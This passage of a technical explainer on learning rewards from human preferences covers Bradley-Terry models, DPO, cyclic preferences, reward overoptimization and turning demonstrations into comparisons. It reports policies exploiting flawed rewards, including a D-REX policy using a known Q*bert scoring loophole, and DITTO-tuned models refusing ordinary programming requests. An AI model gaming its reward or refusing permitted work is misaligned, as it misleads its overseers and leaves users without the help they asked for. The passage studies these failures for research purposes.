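In the original DPO experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. GPT-4 judged the outputs in much of that testing. DPO is simpler because it needs no sampling during training. But Kaufmann and colleagues point out that developers can test a separate reward model in isolation and use it to score new, unlabelled behaviour. Basic DPO learns only from the pairs already in the dataset.

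### Ties, mistakes and the scale of the reward

Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labellers to mark responses of similar quality as tied, then dropped the ties before fitting the reward model. Dropping them discards some information, since a tie suggests that the two rewards are close. Christiano and colleagues instead counted a tie as half a preference in each direction, which trains the model to give the two responses similar rewards. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) extends DPO to handle ties.

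People also disagree about which response is better. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, each labeller would have picked the more popular response about 84% of the time. Bradley-Terry allows for disagreement about close pairs, but it gives a careless mistake on an obvious pair a very low probability. If the reward model scores one response 5 points above the other, the opposite choice has a probability of less than 1%, and a single mistake adds about 5 to the loss. To limit this penalty, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the loss from any one mistake below about 3.

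Random labelling mistakes do less damage than mistakes that labellers share. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added Bradley-Terry noise to 300,000 comparisons, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. Reward models trained on the noisy labels still improved with more data, and the curve had much the same shape as it did without the added noise. However, the noise fell mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label matters least. Shared mistakes do not average out. If most labellers are swayed by a confident tone, the reward model will learn to score that tone highly.

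Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups to test how well reward models predict the preferences of people they weren't trained on. Models trained on four of the groups predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. So the models had learned mostly shared preferences, although the test cannot distinguish these from shared mistakes.

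Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't affect the predicted preferences or the trained policy, but multiplying the rewards by a constant changes both. Doubling all three rewards in the example raises the predicted probability of A over B from 0.69 to 0.83 and, at the same $\beta$, raises A's share of the policy's output from 0.64 to 0.91. Doubling the rewards has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$.

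Disagreement between labellers determines the scale of the reward scores. If people choose A over B 69 times in 100, the best-fitting difference between their scores is 0.8. A single ranking contains no disagreement, so the reward model can keep lowering its loss by spreading the scores further apart. Doubling the scores lowers the loss from 0.88 to 0.37, and tripling them lowers it further. This is one reason to stop training early. Ouyang and colleagues made only one pass through their comparisons because the model quickly overfitted with further passes.

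### Which comparisons to ask for

To ask people about the pairs of clips the reward model was least sure of, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and chose the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

Close pairs can also cause trouble in DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models rate responses. It divided the pairs into three groups by the gap between the winner's rating and the loser's, then trained a policy on 5,000 pairs from each group. Policies trained on narrower gaps did worse. One likely cause is that the DPO loss depends only on the difference between a term for the winner and a term for the loser, so training can lower the probability of both responses as long as the loser's falls further.

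The usual remedy is to discard close pairs. Pang and colleagues kept them but applied supervised fine-tuning to the better response, using DPO only for clearer pairs. This beat ordinary DPO on three benchmarks scored by AI judges. The approach makes sense if both responses in a close pair tend to be good, since the higher-rated one is worth copying even if it may not be better. But the ratings came from language models, so the wrong response may simply have been rated higher in some close pairs.

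*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a theory of why models can learn more from some datasets than from others. One of its two main quantities is the *margin* of a pair, which is the difference between the true scores of its two items. The reward model still orders the pair correctly if its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin itself, so rough estimates are good enough when margins are wide.

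*Connectivity* measures how well the comparisons link responses together. Suppose the editor compares A with B and C with D, but never compares A or B with C or D. Adding 10 to the scores of C and D would change no prediction about the compared pairs but could reverse the order of A and C, so connectivity is zero. A neural network can generalize from one response to another, so the general definition uses the reward functions the network could represent. It is based on the two that differ least on the compared pairs, relative to how much they differ on the responses used for testing.

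Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the share of test pairs in the right order is at least

$$\Pr\big(|\text{margin}| \ge k\big) - \frac{D \cdot C}{k^2 \lambda}$$

for any threshold $k$ above zero. $\lambda$ is the connectivity, $D$ is a constant, and $C$ grows with the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Low connectivity makes the subtracted term larger, so the same accuracy guarantee needs more data. Narrow margins force $k$ down, which has the same effect. The proof assumes that the true score is among those the network can represent.

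In simulations with 16 items, widening the narrowest margins helped most when data was scarce. Making the losing items extremely easy or hard to beat lowered connectivity. Accuracy was poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

The researchers also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which both emphasise safety, had fairly wide margins but low connectivity to the test data, and models trained on them reached 74% and 75% accuracy. SHP had narrower margins but much higher connectivity, and its model reached 78%. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself reached 82%. These results fit the theory, but they cover only four datasets, and the UltraFeedback model was tested on the same kind of data it was trained on. PKU-SafeRLHF also led to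 slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity.

Developers can get more preference pairs from the same number of human judgements by choosing the order of the comparisons. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this called SeqRank. A person compares each new clip either with the previous one or, in the version called root comparison, with the best clip so far. If B beats C and then A beats B, the algorithm adds the pair A over C without another judgement. If A beats both B and C, it can't infer which of B and C is preferred.

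Comparing each clip with the previous one gives an average of about 1.39 pairs per judgement in a long session, and comparing it with the best so far gives about 2. For 100 judgements, that is roughly 139 and 192 pairs. The inferred pairs don't contain new human evidence. Any reward that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so the extra pair mainly adds weight to the existing judgements. A mistake about which clip is the current best can also produce several wrong pairs.

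With error-free simulated judges, root comparison raised total reward on five movement tasks by 29% over ordinary pairs, and success on six manipulation tasks by 25%. Almost two-thirds of the movement gain came from one task, making a four-legged robot walk, where results varied widely between runs. Tests with people are small but encouraging. Five participants trained policies from scratch with 200 judgements, and root comparison beat ordinary pairs by 47.7%. People also rated it more satisfying to use, at 3.93 out of 5 against 2.20. On a real robot arm placing a block, success rose from 34% to 51% with 800 judgements. People may find it easier to compare each clip with a familiar favourite than to judge two new ones.

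### When one score cannot represent the preferences

All of this assumes that a single score per response can explain people's choices. Pukdee and colleagues give a condition under which it can. If, for each prompt, the process that produces the winning response is independent of the process that produces the losing one, Bradley-Terry fits the preferences exactly. The score is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)},$$

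where $p_+$ is the probability of $y$ among winners and $p_-$ its probability among losers. The converse is weaker: if Bradley-Terry fits a dataset, some independent process would have produced the same preferences, though the real process may have been different.

A developer can meet this condition by taking winners from one source and losers from another. The score then measures how much more typical a response is of the first source than of the second. That is the same as measuring quality only if the sources differ in nothing else. If an editor makes a winner by correcting one date in a loser, the two are not independent, and Bradley-Terry may fit badly. Independence is hard to test in data as complex as text.

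When real preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, training still settles on the Bradley-Terry fit closest to them, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted preferences were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the model held and by 6.6 when it did not. More data brought the scores closer to the best Bradley-Terry fit in both cases, but it could not remove the error caused by using the wrong model.

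Bradley-Terry fails most clearly on cyclic preferences. Suppose three editors rank summaries X, Y and Z. One prefers X to Y to Z, another Y to Z to X, and another Z to X to Y. Each editor is consistent, but two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, a cycle known as Condorcet's paradox. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. If all three pairs are equally common, Bradley-Terry fits best by giving the summaries equal scores and predicting 50% for each pair.

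One person can have cyclic preferences too. Suppose summary X ranks first in accuracy, second in brevity and third in readability. Y ranks first in readability, second in accuracy and third in brevity, and Z ranks first in brevity, second in readability and third in accuracy. An editor who picks whichever summary is better on two of the three qualities will prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Asking for a full ranking would force the editor to contradict at least one of these preferences, and the data would not show the cycle.

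In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) train on the pairwise preferences without first reducing them to rewards. They aim for a policy that no other policy would beat, on average, when people compare the two. With X, Y and Z, that policy writes each a third of the time, because always writing the same one would lose to one of the others. They call this kind of problem a Markov decision contest, and ordinary reinforcement learning is a special case of it.

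Earlier methods of this sort worked best when a task had few steps. For finite problems in which every policy settles into one long-run pattern of behaviour, Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal while looking only at the current state. They also prove that an algorithm can find such a policy exactly in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

For larger problems, they propose Hedged Policy Iteration. In each round, the algorithm estimates how an action's results compare with those of the policy's usual behaviour, then multiplies the action's probability by an exponential of that estimate. The final policy averages over the rounds. Under a further technical condition, the gap to the best policy shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

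They tested it on 13 simulated robot tasks with up to 2,048 steps each, two of which had cyclic preferences. The researchers conclude that it learns significantly faster than an earlier method, Self-Play Preference Optimization, but their summary of the evidence is weaker. It says that in 12 of the 13 tasks, the new method's confidence interval was higher than the old one's or overlapped with it. Programs supplied the preferences, so the experiments also don't show how often human feedback on text is cyclic enough to justify the change.

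### Optimising a fixed reward too hard

A reward model can fit its comparisons well and still mislead the policy. Suppose there is a fourth summary, D, in a strange style that the editor has never seen. The reward model gives it 3.0, although the editor would give it −2. The rewards for A, B and C are correct. The reference policy writes D once in a thousand attempts, and B's probability drops to 0.499 to make room. Lowering $\beta$ then has this effect:

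| Policy | Probability of D | Reward according to the model | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 1.2% | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 11% | 1.11 | 0.58 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 86% | 2.73 | −1.56 |

As the policy trains on the fitted reward, its score under that reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises, levels off and then collapses. A rare error in the fitted reward hardly matters until training pushes the policy toward the cases where the error occurs.

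Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised policies against them, and watched what happened to the gold score. It rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, reinforcement learning followed

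$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. A slightly different curve fitted best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the result, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

Part of the shortfall comes from selection. If a score equals true quality plus random error, the top scorers will tend to have lucky errors. When quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, only half of the apparent gain is real. But selection alone cannot make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the ones in the training comparisons. If longer answers were always better in those comparisons, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit,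 and the policy will produce answers well past the length at which longer stops being better.

DPO also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve described DPO-type methods when GPT-4 judged quality. Correcting for length did not eliminate the overoptimization.

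The KL penalty is the standard defence, and in the table a higher $\beta$ prevents the collapse. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Aouad and colleagues ask how far a policy should move, given how many comparisons trained its reward model. In a simplified setting, they prove that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

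$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ \mathrm{KL})}$$

for $M$ comparisons. The KL allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller allowance wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Their experiments again used a large reward model in place of people. From 600 comparisons to 300,000, the best gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only about 40% over that range. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, and the researchers have yet to test the rule with human labels or with actual policy training.

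Fresh labels help because they cover the outputs the current policy produces. An editor would see D once in a thousand summaries from the reference policy, but about once in ten from the policy at $\beta = 0.5$. The editor would soon rank D last, and a new reward model would learn to score it low. A frozen reward model never gets that correction, and freezing the reward model has also caused failures in Atari games. InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from its supervised policies, with some from policies trained by reinforcement learning.

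Gao and colleagues use their curve to estimate that if training covers the same total distance in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by $b\,d \log k$. This assumes that every round follows the same curve and that the distances add up, neither of which they tested. The formula also cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Even where it holds, new labels reduce only the loss from unfamiliar responses, and the policy will still favour responses that the latest reward model happens to overrate.

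## Turning demonstrations into labelled comparisons

Fresh comparisons keep a reward model accurate, but every round takes more of the editor's time. Many developers already have demonstrations that they have used only for supervised fine-tuning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) gives another reason to reuse them: collecting preferences can mean sharing data with annotators or a commercial model, which privacy rules may forbid.

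Methods for turning a demonstration into a comparison automatically add a rejected response and, in the simplest case, label the demonstration as preferred. They differ mainly in where the rejected response comes from, and therefore in what must be true for the label to be correct.

### A demonstration as a choice

An editor who writes one summary has passed over every other summary they could have written. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, build a general theory of feedback on this idea. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who tends to pick options with a higher reward. For feedback that is itself a behaviour, the probability of choosing option $c$ from the set $\mathcal{C}$ is

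$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\eta\, r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\eta\, r(c')}}.$$

The number $\eta$ describes how reliably the person picks the best option. When $\eta$ is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they almost always choose the best one.

$\mathcal{C}$ contains two responses in a comparison, and everything the person could have done in a demonstration. For a comparison with $\eta = 1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. With the same rewards as before, the editor would write A with probability 0.61 if A, B and C were the only possible summaries, but would pick A with probability 0.69 in a choice between A and B alone.

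A demonstration is more informative than a comparison because the person chooses it from a larger set of alternatives. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns about the rug but nothing about the goal. If the person demonstrates that path instead, the robot can infer that they also prefer it to every path that stops short of the goal, so fewer reward functions are consistent with the demonstration.

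But the larger set is also a guess, because nobody records which options a demonstrator considered, whereas a person making a comparison sees both. If the editor had a 40-word limit and the set includes longer options, the algorithm will infer that the editor dislikes detail. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong choice set can lead to a worse reward.

The sum in the formula is also impossible to compute for text, because it runs over every possible summary. Sampling gets round this. Suppose the editor writes summary $y$ with probability $p_E(y)$, and a program draws an alternative with probability $q(y)$. Given the two summaries $a$ and $b$ in random order, the probability that $a$ is the editor's is

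$$\frac{p_E(a)\,q(b)}{p_E(a)\,q(b) + p_E(b)\,q(a)} = \sigma\big(f(a) - f(b)\big), \qquad f(y) = \log \frac{p_E(y)}{q(y)}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $f$ in place of the reward, so the usual loss applies directly to a demonstration and one sampled alternative. Under the choice formula, $\log p_E(y)$ equals $\eta\, r(y)$ plus a constant. If the program drew alternatives uniformly, $q$ would cancel and $f$ would give the reward up to its scale. But uniformly drawn text is gibberish, so the alternatives usually come from a model. Then $f$ equals $\eta\, r(y) - \log q(y)$ plus a constant, and the editor's habits raise $f$ only where the model does not already share them.

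Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning approximated the sum with importance sampling, which corrects for this by dividing each sampled term by the probability of drawing it. The pairwise methods below omit this correction. Sun objects that DPO and related methods assume a Bradley-Terry score exists. Pairs built from two independent sources do have such a score, as Pukdee and colleagues showed, but it does not necessarily measure quality.

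If an editor revises a summary the model wrote, the demonstration already contains both sides of a comparison, with the revision preferred to the original. Jeon and colleagues treat such an improvement as an ordinary comparison. The label is relatively reliable because the editor has read both versions.

### Demonstrations against the model's own answers

The simplest source of losers is the model in training. Researchers had already labelled demonstration clips as better than a policy's own clips in Atari games in 2018. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, made the idea into a complete training method for text, called SPIN. It starts with a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, then repeats four steps:

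1. The current model writes a response to each prompt in the demonstration set.
2. A program pairs each response with the demonstration for that prompt and labels the demonstration as the winner.
3. Training minimises the DPO loss on these pairs, with the model from step 1 as the reference.
4. The updated model takes over, and the next round starts with new responses.

Chen and colleagues ran this on 50,000 prompts. One was a question about how most commuters travel in Southampton. The demonstration includes a disclaimer that it has no current data, but describes buses as historically the most popular. The model's original answer gives precise figures, including 55% for cars, which Chen and colleagues suspect it made up. After one round, the model's answer includes a disclaimer that it lacks recent statistics and gives no percentages. The model seems to have learned a good habit from the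 label. But nobody checked whether buses or cars are more popular, and the label would have favoured the demonstration either way. The demonstration didn't come from a person either, because the dataset consists of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models.

The labels are right if the demonstrations are better than what the model writes, which becomes less likely as the model improves. Chen and colleagues prove that training with this loss can't further improve a model whose responses already follow the same distribution as the demonstrations. Their model's average benchmark score rose by 2.66 points in the first round and 1.32 in the second, and later gains shrank towards zero. They acknowledge that fixed demonstrations limit how much the method can improve a model. If the model already writes better than the demonstrators, most of the labels are wrong, and training makes the model worse.

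How far each round moves the model depends on $\beta$, the same constant as in DPO. With enough data and perfect optimisation, the model after round $t$ satisfies

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the editor opens with the main event in 80% of summaries and the model does so in 50%, with no other differences between them. With $\beta = 1$, a single round takes the model to 80%. With $\beta = 2$, it reaches 67% and approaches 80% over later rounds. With $\beta = 0.5$, it overshoots to 94%, then returns to 50% in the next round. Real training stops well short of the perfect solution, so it won't necessarily oscillate like this, but Chen and colleagues note that a larger $\beta$ makes training more stable as the model gets close to the demonstrations.

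### Alternatives from the same state

In a game or a robot simulator, a program can return to the moment when the demonstrator acted and try a different action. Rahtz, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design*, used this to train a policy for Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the player must land a spacecraft gently between two flags. The craft is hard to fly with its basic controls, so they first trained four simple policies. One steadied the descent, two flew slowly left or right, and one shut off the engines for the final drop.

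At each step of a demonstration, the program ran all four policies briefly from the current state and showed the person the resulting clips. The person picked one, and the game continued from the end of that clip. Each pick gave three comparisons, with the chosen clip preferred to each of the others. The researchers then fitted a reward model to the comparisons and trained a policy on it, as Christiano and colleagues had done.

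These labels are better supported than SPIN's because the person sees the alternatives. They can still mislead if the person picks a clip for what it makes possible later. For example, a reward model that only adds up the rewards of the frames in the clip may score a drift to the left below a steady descent. If all four clips are bad, one is still labelled the winner. The method is harder to apply to old recordings because the simulator has to restore each recorded state exactly, and the label is correct only if the expert would have rejected alternatives they never saw.

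A policy trained on eight demonstrated landings, about 15 minutes of a person's time, landed successfully in over 90% of episodes, while the demonstrations succeeded 80% of the time. With the same 15 minutes, the method of Christiano and colleagues worked in one run out of three. In the other two, the policy hovered in mid-air and so never produced a landing for the person to prefer. An imitation method in which the person corrected the policy's actions did learn to land, but it often crashed or missed the target.

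The equal time limits make the result look stronger than it is, because defining the four simple policies took about another hour of human work, including labelling some 400 examples for each goal, and the baselines received no such input. With three runs of one small game, the study is decent evidence that people give better comparisons when they can steer towards the situations that matter, but it provides little evidence about how much human time the method saves in total.

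### Demonstrations ranked by quality

Demonstrations often vary in quality. If someone can rank them, each can serve as the winner in comparisons with those below it, and a model no longer has to generate the losing examples. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces a version of this called T-REX. It learns a reward for each state so that higher-ranked demonstrations have higher totals, using the same pairwise loss as a reward model for text. It then trains a policy on that reward.

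Twelve ranked games give only 66 pairs, too few to train a neural network on screen images. T-REX therefore cuts the games into short clips and gives each clip the rank of the game it came from. For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long. This assumes that every part of a better game is better, which is often false because a good game can contain stretches of poor play. To reduce labelling errors, they never compared a clip from the worse game with an earlier clip from the better one. Otherwise, the advanced stages of a poor game could be ranked below the opening of a good one.

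SPIN trains a model to match the demonstrations, but a ranking also shows how better examples differ from worse ones, so a policy trained on a reward fitted to it may surpass the best demonstration. Counting the best of three training runs, the policy did so in seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled the best demonstration's score in four. If an editor's better summaries had fewer asides, a reward fitted to their ranking might favour summaries with none. It might equally favour ever shorter summaries if the better ones also happened to be shorter.

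Something similar happened in Pong, where the reward came to favour long games without a clear winner. In Hero, the policy scored zero, although the best demonstration scored 13,235.

The game's own score supplied the ranking in those tests. Brown and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare the videos, and took the most common of six answers for each pair. These labels were right between 63% and 88% of the time, depending on the game, and the policy still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In a separate test with a simulated hopping robot, T-REX still worked when about 15% of the pairs were labelled wrongly. The researchers also ranked a learner's attempts in the order it made them, assuming later ones were better. This needed no judge, and on most of the robot tasks it worked about as well as the true ranking.

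Ranking also fails when demonstrators are equally good at different things. Kim and colleagues point out that the method needs strict preferences, which two equally good specialists do not provide. If one editor writes excellent sports summaries and another writes excellent financial ones, ranking either editor higher would teach the reward model to prefer that editor's subject.

### Losers made by adding noise

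If nobody can rank the demonstrations, a program can generate worse ones for comparison. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) first clone the demonstrator's behaviour by supervised learning. They then add increasing amounts of noise by replacing a larger share of the clone's actions with random ones. Their method, D-REX, ranks runs with less noise above runs with more and uses T-REX to learn a reward from that ranking. In Atari games, D-REX started from ten demonstrations and generated 20 runs at each of five noise levels, which gives 4,000 pairs of runs from different levels.

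The labels are correct if performance falls as noise rises, which is plausible. Suppose the clone chooses the right action in 60% of 1,000 steps, with many possible actions at each step. It makes 400 mistakes without noise, about 700 when half its actions are replaced with random ones, and nearly 1,000 when all of them are. Brown and colleagues measured performance on nine tasks and found that it fell almost steadily as noise rose. But the clone has to be clearly better than random without noise, and noise can sometimes help, for example by freeing a robot stuck against a wall. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also cautions that the assumption that noise lowers performance may not hold in more complex domains.

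D-REX did better than the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three runs. In Q*bert, it did so by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The exception was Pong, where the policy lost by 9.5 points on average, although the best demonstration had won by 14. Because noisy policies die sooner, D-REX might have merely learned to reward staying alive. To test this, the researchers trained a policy on a reward of one point per time step, and D-REX beat it in every Atari game except Pong.

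A reward model can learn little from labels of this kind even when they are correct. A program could corrupt an editor's summaries by swapping in random words, and the cleaner version would almost always be better. The reward model would learn to recognise garbled text, which would not help it choose between two fluent summaries. Brown and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that the reward does not depend on features that are equally common at every noise level. This is useful for irrelevant details, but it also means the reward misses faults that the noise does not change, such as a demonstrator's habit of omitting the date.

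T-REX and D-REX fit the reward once and then leave it fixed. *Imitating the Imperfect* observes that the policy can then reach states that never appeared in the demonstrations, where the reward may be wrong. Retraining critics during learning is meant to reduce this problem.

### Later checkpoints over earlier ones

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these ideas to adapt a language model to one person's writing. Its method, DITTO, needs fewer than ten demonstrations. DITTO briefly fine-tunes the model on them, samples several responses to each prompt, pairs the demonstrations with these samples, and trains on the pairs with DPO. It then samples again from the updated model. It ranks the demonstrations first, then samples from the latest checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training), then samples from earlier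 checkpoints.

In a batch of 100 pairs, 70 pair a demonstration with a sample from the current model, and 20 pair one with an older sample. In both kinds, the demonstration is labelled as preferred. The other 10 pair samples from two checkpoints, with the later checkpoint's sample labelled as preferred. The first two kinds assume that the person writes better, by their own standards, than any version of the model, which is reasonable when the task is to sound like them. The third kind assumes that every update improves the model. Shaikh and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee this, though it tended to hold. In their tests, performance dipped slightly at the second iteration and fell again after more than six, so some of those labels must have marked the worse sample as preferred.

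The first test of DITTO used seven texts from each of 20 writers of emails, blog posts and news articles. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like the writer. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons on average, compared with about 65% for supervised fine-tuning alone. It was the best method for nine of the ten news writers, but for only five of the ten email and blog writers.

In a second test, 16 people each wrote four emails, usually by editing a draft from GPT-4, and then chose between outputs without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of these comparisons and supervised fine-tuning won 55.5%. GPT-4 won 51.6% with the person's emails in its prompt and 46.9% with instructions that the person had written and refined. These results are better evidence than comparisons judged by GPT-4, because the judges were the people whose style the model was meant to learn. Many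 of them were doctoral students used to prompting language models, so inexperience with prompting probably does not explain the 46.9%.

Removing parts of the method shows which labels did the work:

| Version of DITTO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 70.1% |
| Without later-over-earlier pairs | 68.1% |
| Without older samples as losers | 63.6% |
| All samples drawn at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated each round | 45.8% |

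The labels with the weakest justification contributed only two points. Fresh samples mattered far more, which fits the case for on-policy comparisons. The last row raises doubts about SPIN's practice of updating its reference every round. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that these updates cause overfitting when there are only a few demonstrations, but SPIN had tens of thousands.

One of the researchers also labelled 500 pairs of model outputs to see whether ordinary comparisons could match four demonstrations. Training on pairs from the original model did not match the demonstrations, because none of its outputs resembled the style the researcher had in mind. Pairs from a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations worked better, but 500 were still not enough. The test involved one person and 20 pairs of outputs per win rate, so the results are only suggestive.

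Training with DITTO on seven demonstrations took 15 minutes, compared with two for supervised fine-tuning. Models also lost some general ability and tended to refuse programming tasks with "I have no idea how to write code." Switching off the added weights for unrelated requests removed the problem.

### What is in 32 pairs

Suppose the editor has written one summary for each of four articles, and the model writes eight for each. Labelling every demonstration as better than every sample for its article gives 32 pairs, but the editor has supplied only four summaries. If one demonstration is poor, eight labels, a quarter of the dataset, may be wrong. These errors will not average out because they all favour the same text.

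In the theory behind D-REX, Brown and colleagues calculate that each correct comparison, drawn at random from all possible ones, rules out about half of the remaining wrong rewards. Seven such comparisons would eliminate 99% of them, and 32 would leave about one in four billion. The editor's 32 pairs overlap much more than randomly drawn pairs would, because they have only four winners between them and all the losers come from one model.

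More samples can still help. In the DITTO experiments, using ten samples per demonstration instead of two raised the win rate by a relative 21% and made results more consistent between authors, though more than ten added little. The extra samples reveal more about the model's habits, and so about what training has to change, but nothing new about the editor.

Because DPO training starts with the policy equal to the reference, the loss on each pair is at first $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, however good or bad the two summaries are. It falls as the demonstration's implicit reward rises above the sample's:

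| Difference in implicit reward | Predicted probability of the label | Loss per pair | Total for 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 22.2 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.2 |

These differences need only small changes to the policy. With $\beta = 0.1$ and summaries of 40 tokens, a difference of 1 requires the log-probabilities of the two summaries to move apart by 10. This happens if each token of the demonstration becomes about 13% more probable and each token of the sample about 12% less probable. For a difference of 3, the changes are about 45% and 31%.

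A low loss therefore shows that the policy can tell the two sources apart. It may have learned what makes the editor's summaries good, or only that the editor often uses semicolons. Once the sources are easy to separate, the policy also learns little more from the pairs. The size of a DPO update is proportional to one minus the predicted probability, so at a difference of 3 each pair has about a tenth of its initial influence. This is partly why SPIN and DITTO draw new samples from the updated model, whose responses are harder to distinguish from the demonstrations.

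### What the labels leave out

For each article, the editor's summary and the model's eight samples make nine responses, which form 36 possible pairs. Conversion produces labels for only the eight pairs that include the editor's summary. The other 28 pairs, each made up of two model samples, have no label.

Those missing labels can matter. In the example of the council that rejected a plan, samples with "refused" and "approved" both lose to the demonstration, and neither label records that "approved" is a much worse error. Conversion therefore keeps one of the main weaknesses of supervised fine-tuning. The reward model may still rank the two samples correctly, because "refused" is closer in meaning to the demonstration, but the labels don't indicate that closeness in meaning is what matters.

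Brown and colleagues prove the general point with an example of three actions. An expert always takes the first, and the second is far worse than the third. A reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the other two fits the expert's behaviour. This works while the first action is available, but if it stops working, an agent following the learned reward has no reason to avoid the second. Adding one comparison that ranks the third action above the second fixes this. DITTO's ordering of checkpoints is meant to supply such comparisons automatically, but it ranks whole batches of samples by checkpoint age, so it doesn't show which of two samples from the same checkpoint is better.

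The labels also don't show how much better a demonstration is. A sample with one clumsy phrase gets the same label as a sample with an invented death toll. Disagreement between people gives some idea of the difference in quality, but automatic labels never disagree about a pair. With thousands of demonstrations, similar responses will appear among both the preferred and the rejected, and this overlap limits how far apart their scores can move. With only four demonstrations, there is probably no overlap, and the size of the gap depends mostly on $\beta$ and on when training stops.

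Kim and colleagues require someone to supply an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, and they keep only the rewards consistent with all the limits. They construct cases in which their method's error can be made as small as desired, while a reward fitted to a ranking stays wrong by a fixed amount. Their guarantee depends on the limits being true. If someone declares a mediocre demonstrator nearly perfect, the method can discard the correct reward.

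An editor with an hour to spare would therefore do better to compare the model's samples with one another than to confirm that the demonstrations are better. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern in small simulated tasks where an algorithm chose which feedback to request. Demonstrations were most informative at first, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later for refining it.

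## Learning a reward from demonstrations while the policy improves

Pairs of demonstrations and samples become outdated as the policy changes. If the model stops opening its summaries with "This article discusses" and starts ending them with a moral, a reward fitted to the old pairs may not penalize the moral, because none of the rejected summaries had one.

SPIN and DITTO draw new losing samples for this reason. Other methods keep an explicit reward and refit it to the policy's latest outputs, in some cases at every training step. The reward comes from a *critic*, a model trained to distinguish demonstrations from policy outputs. The policy gets a higher reward when the critic classifies its output as a demonstration.

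### Deriving the update

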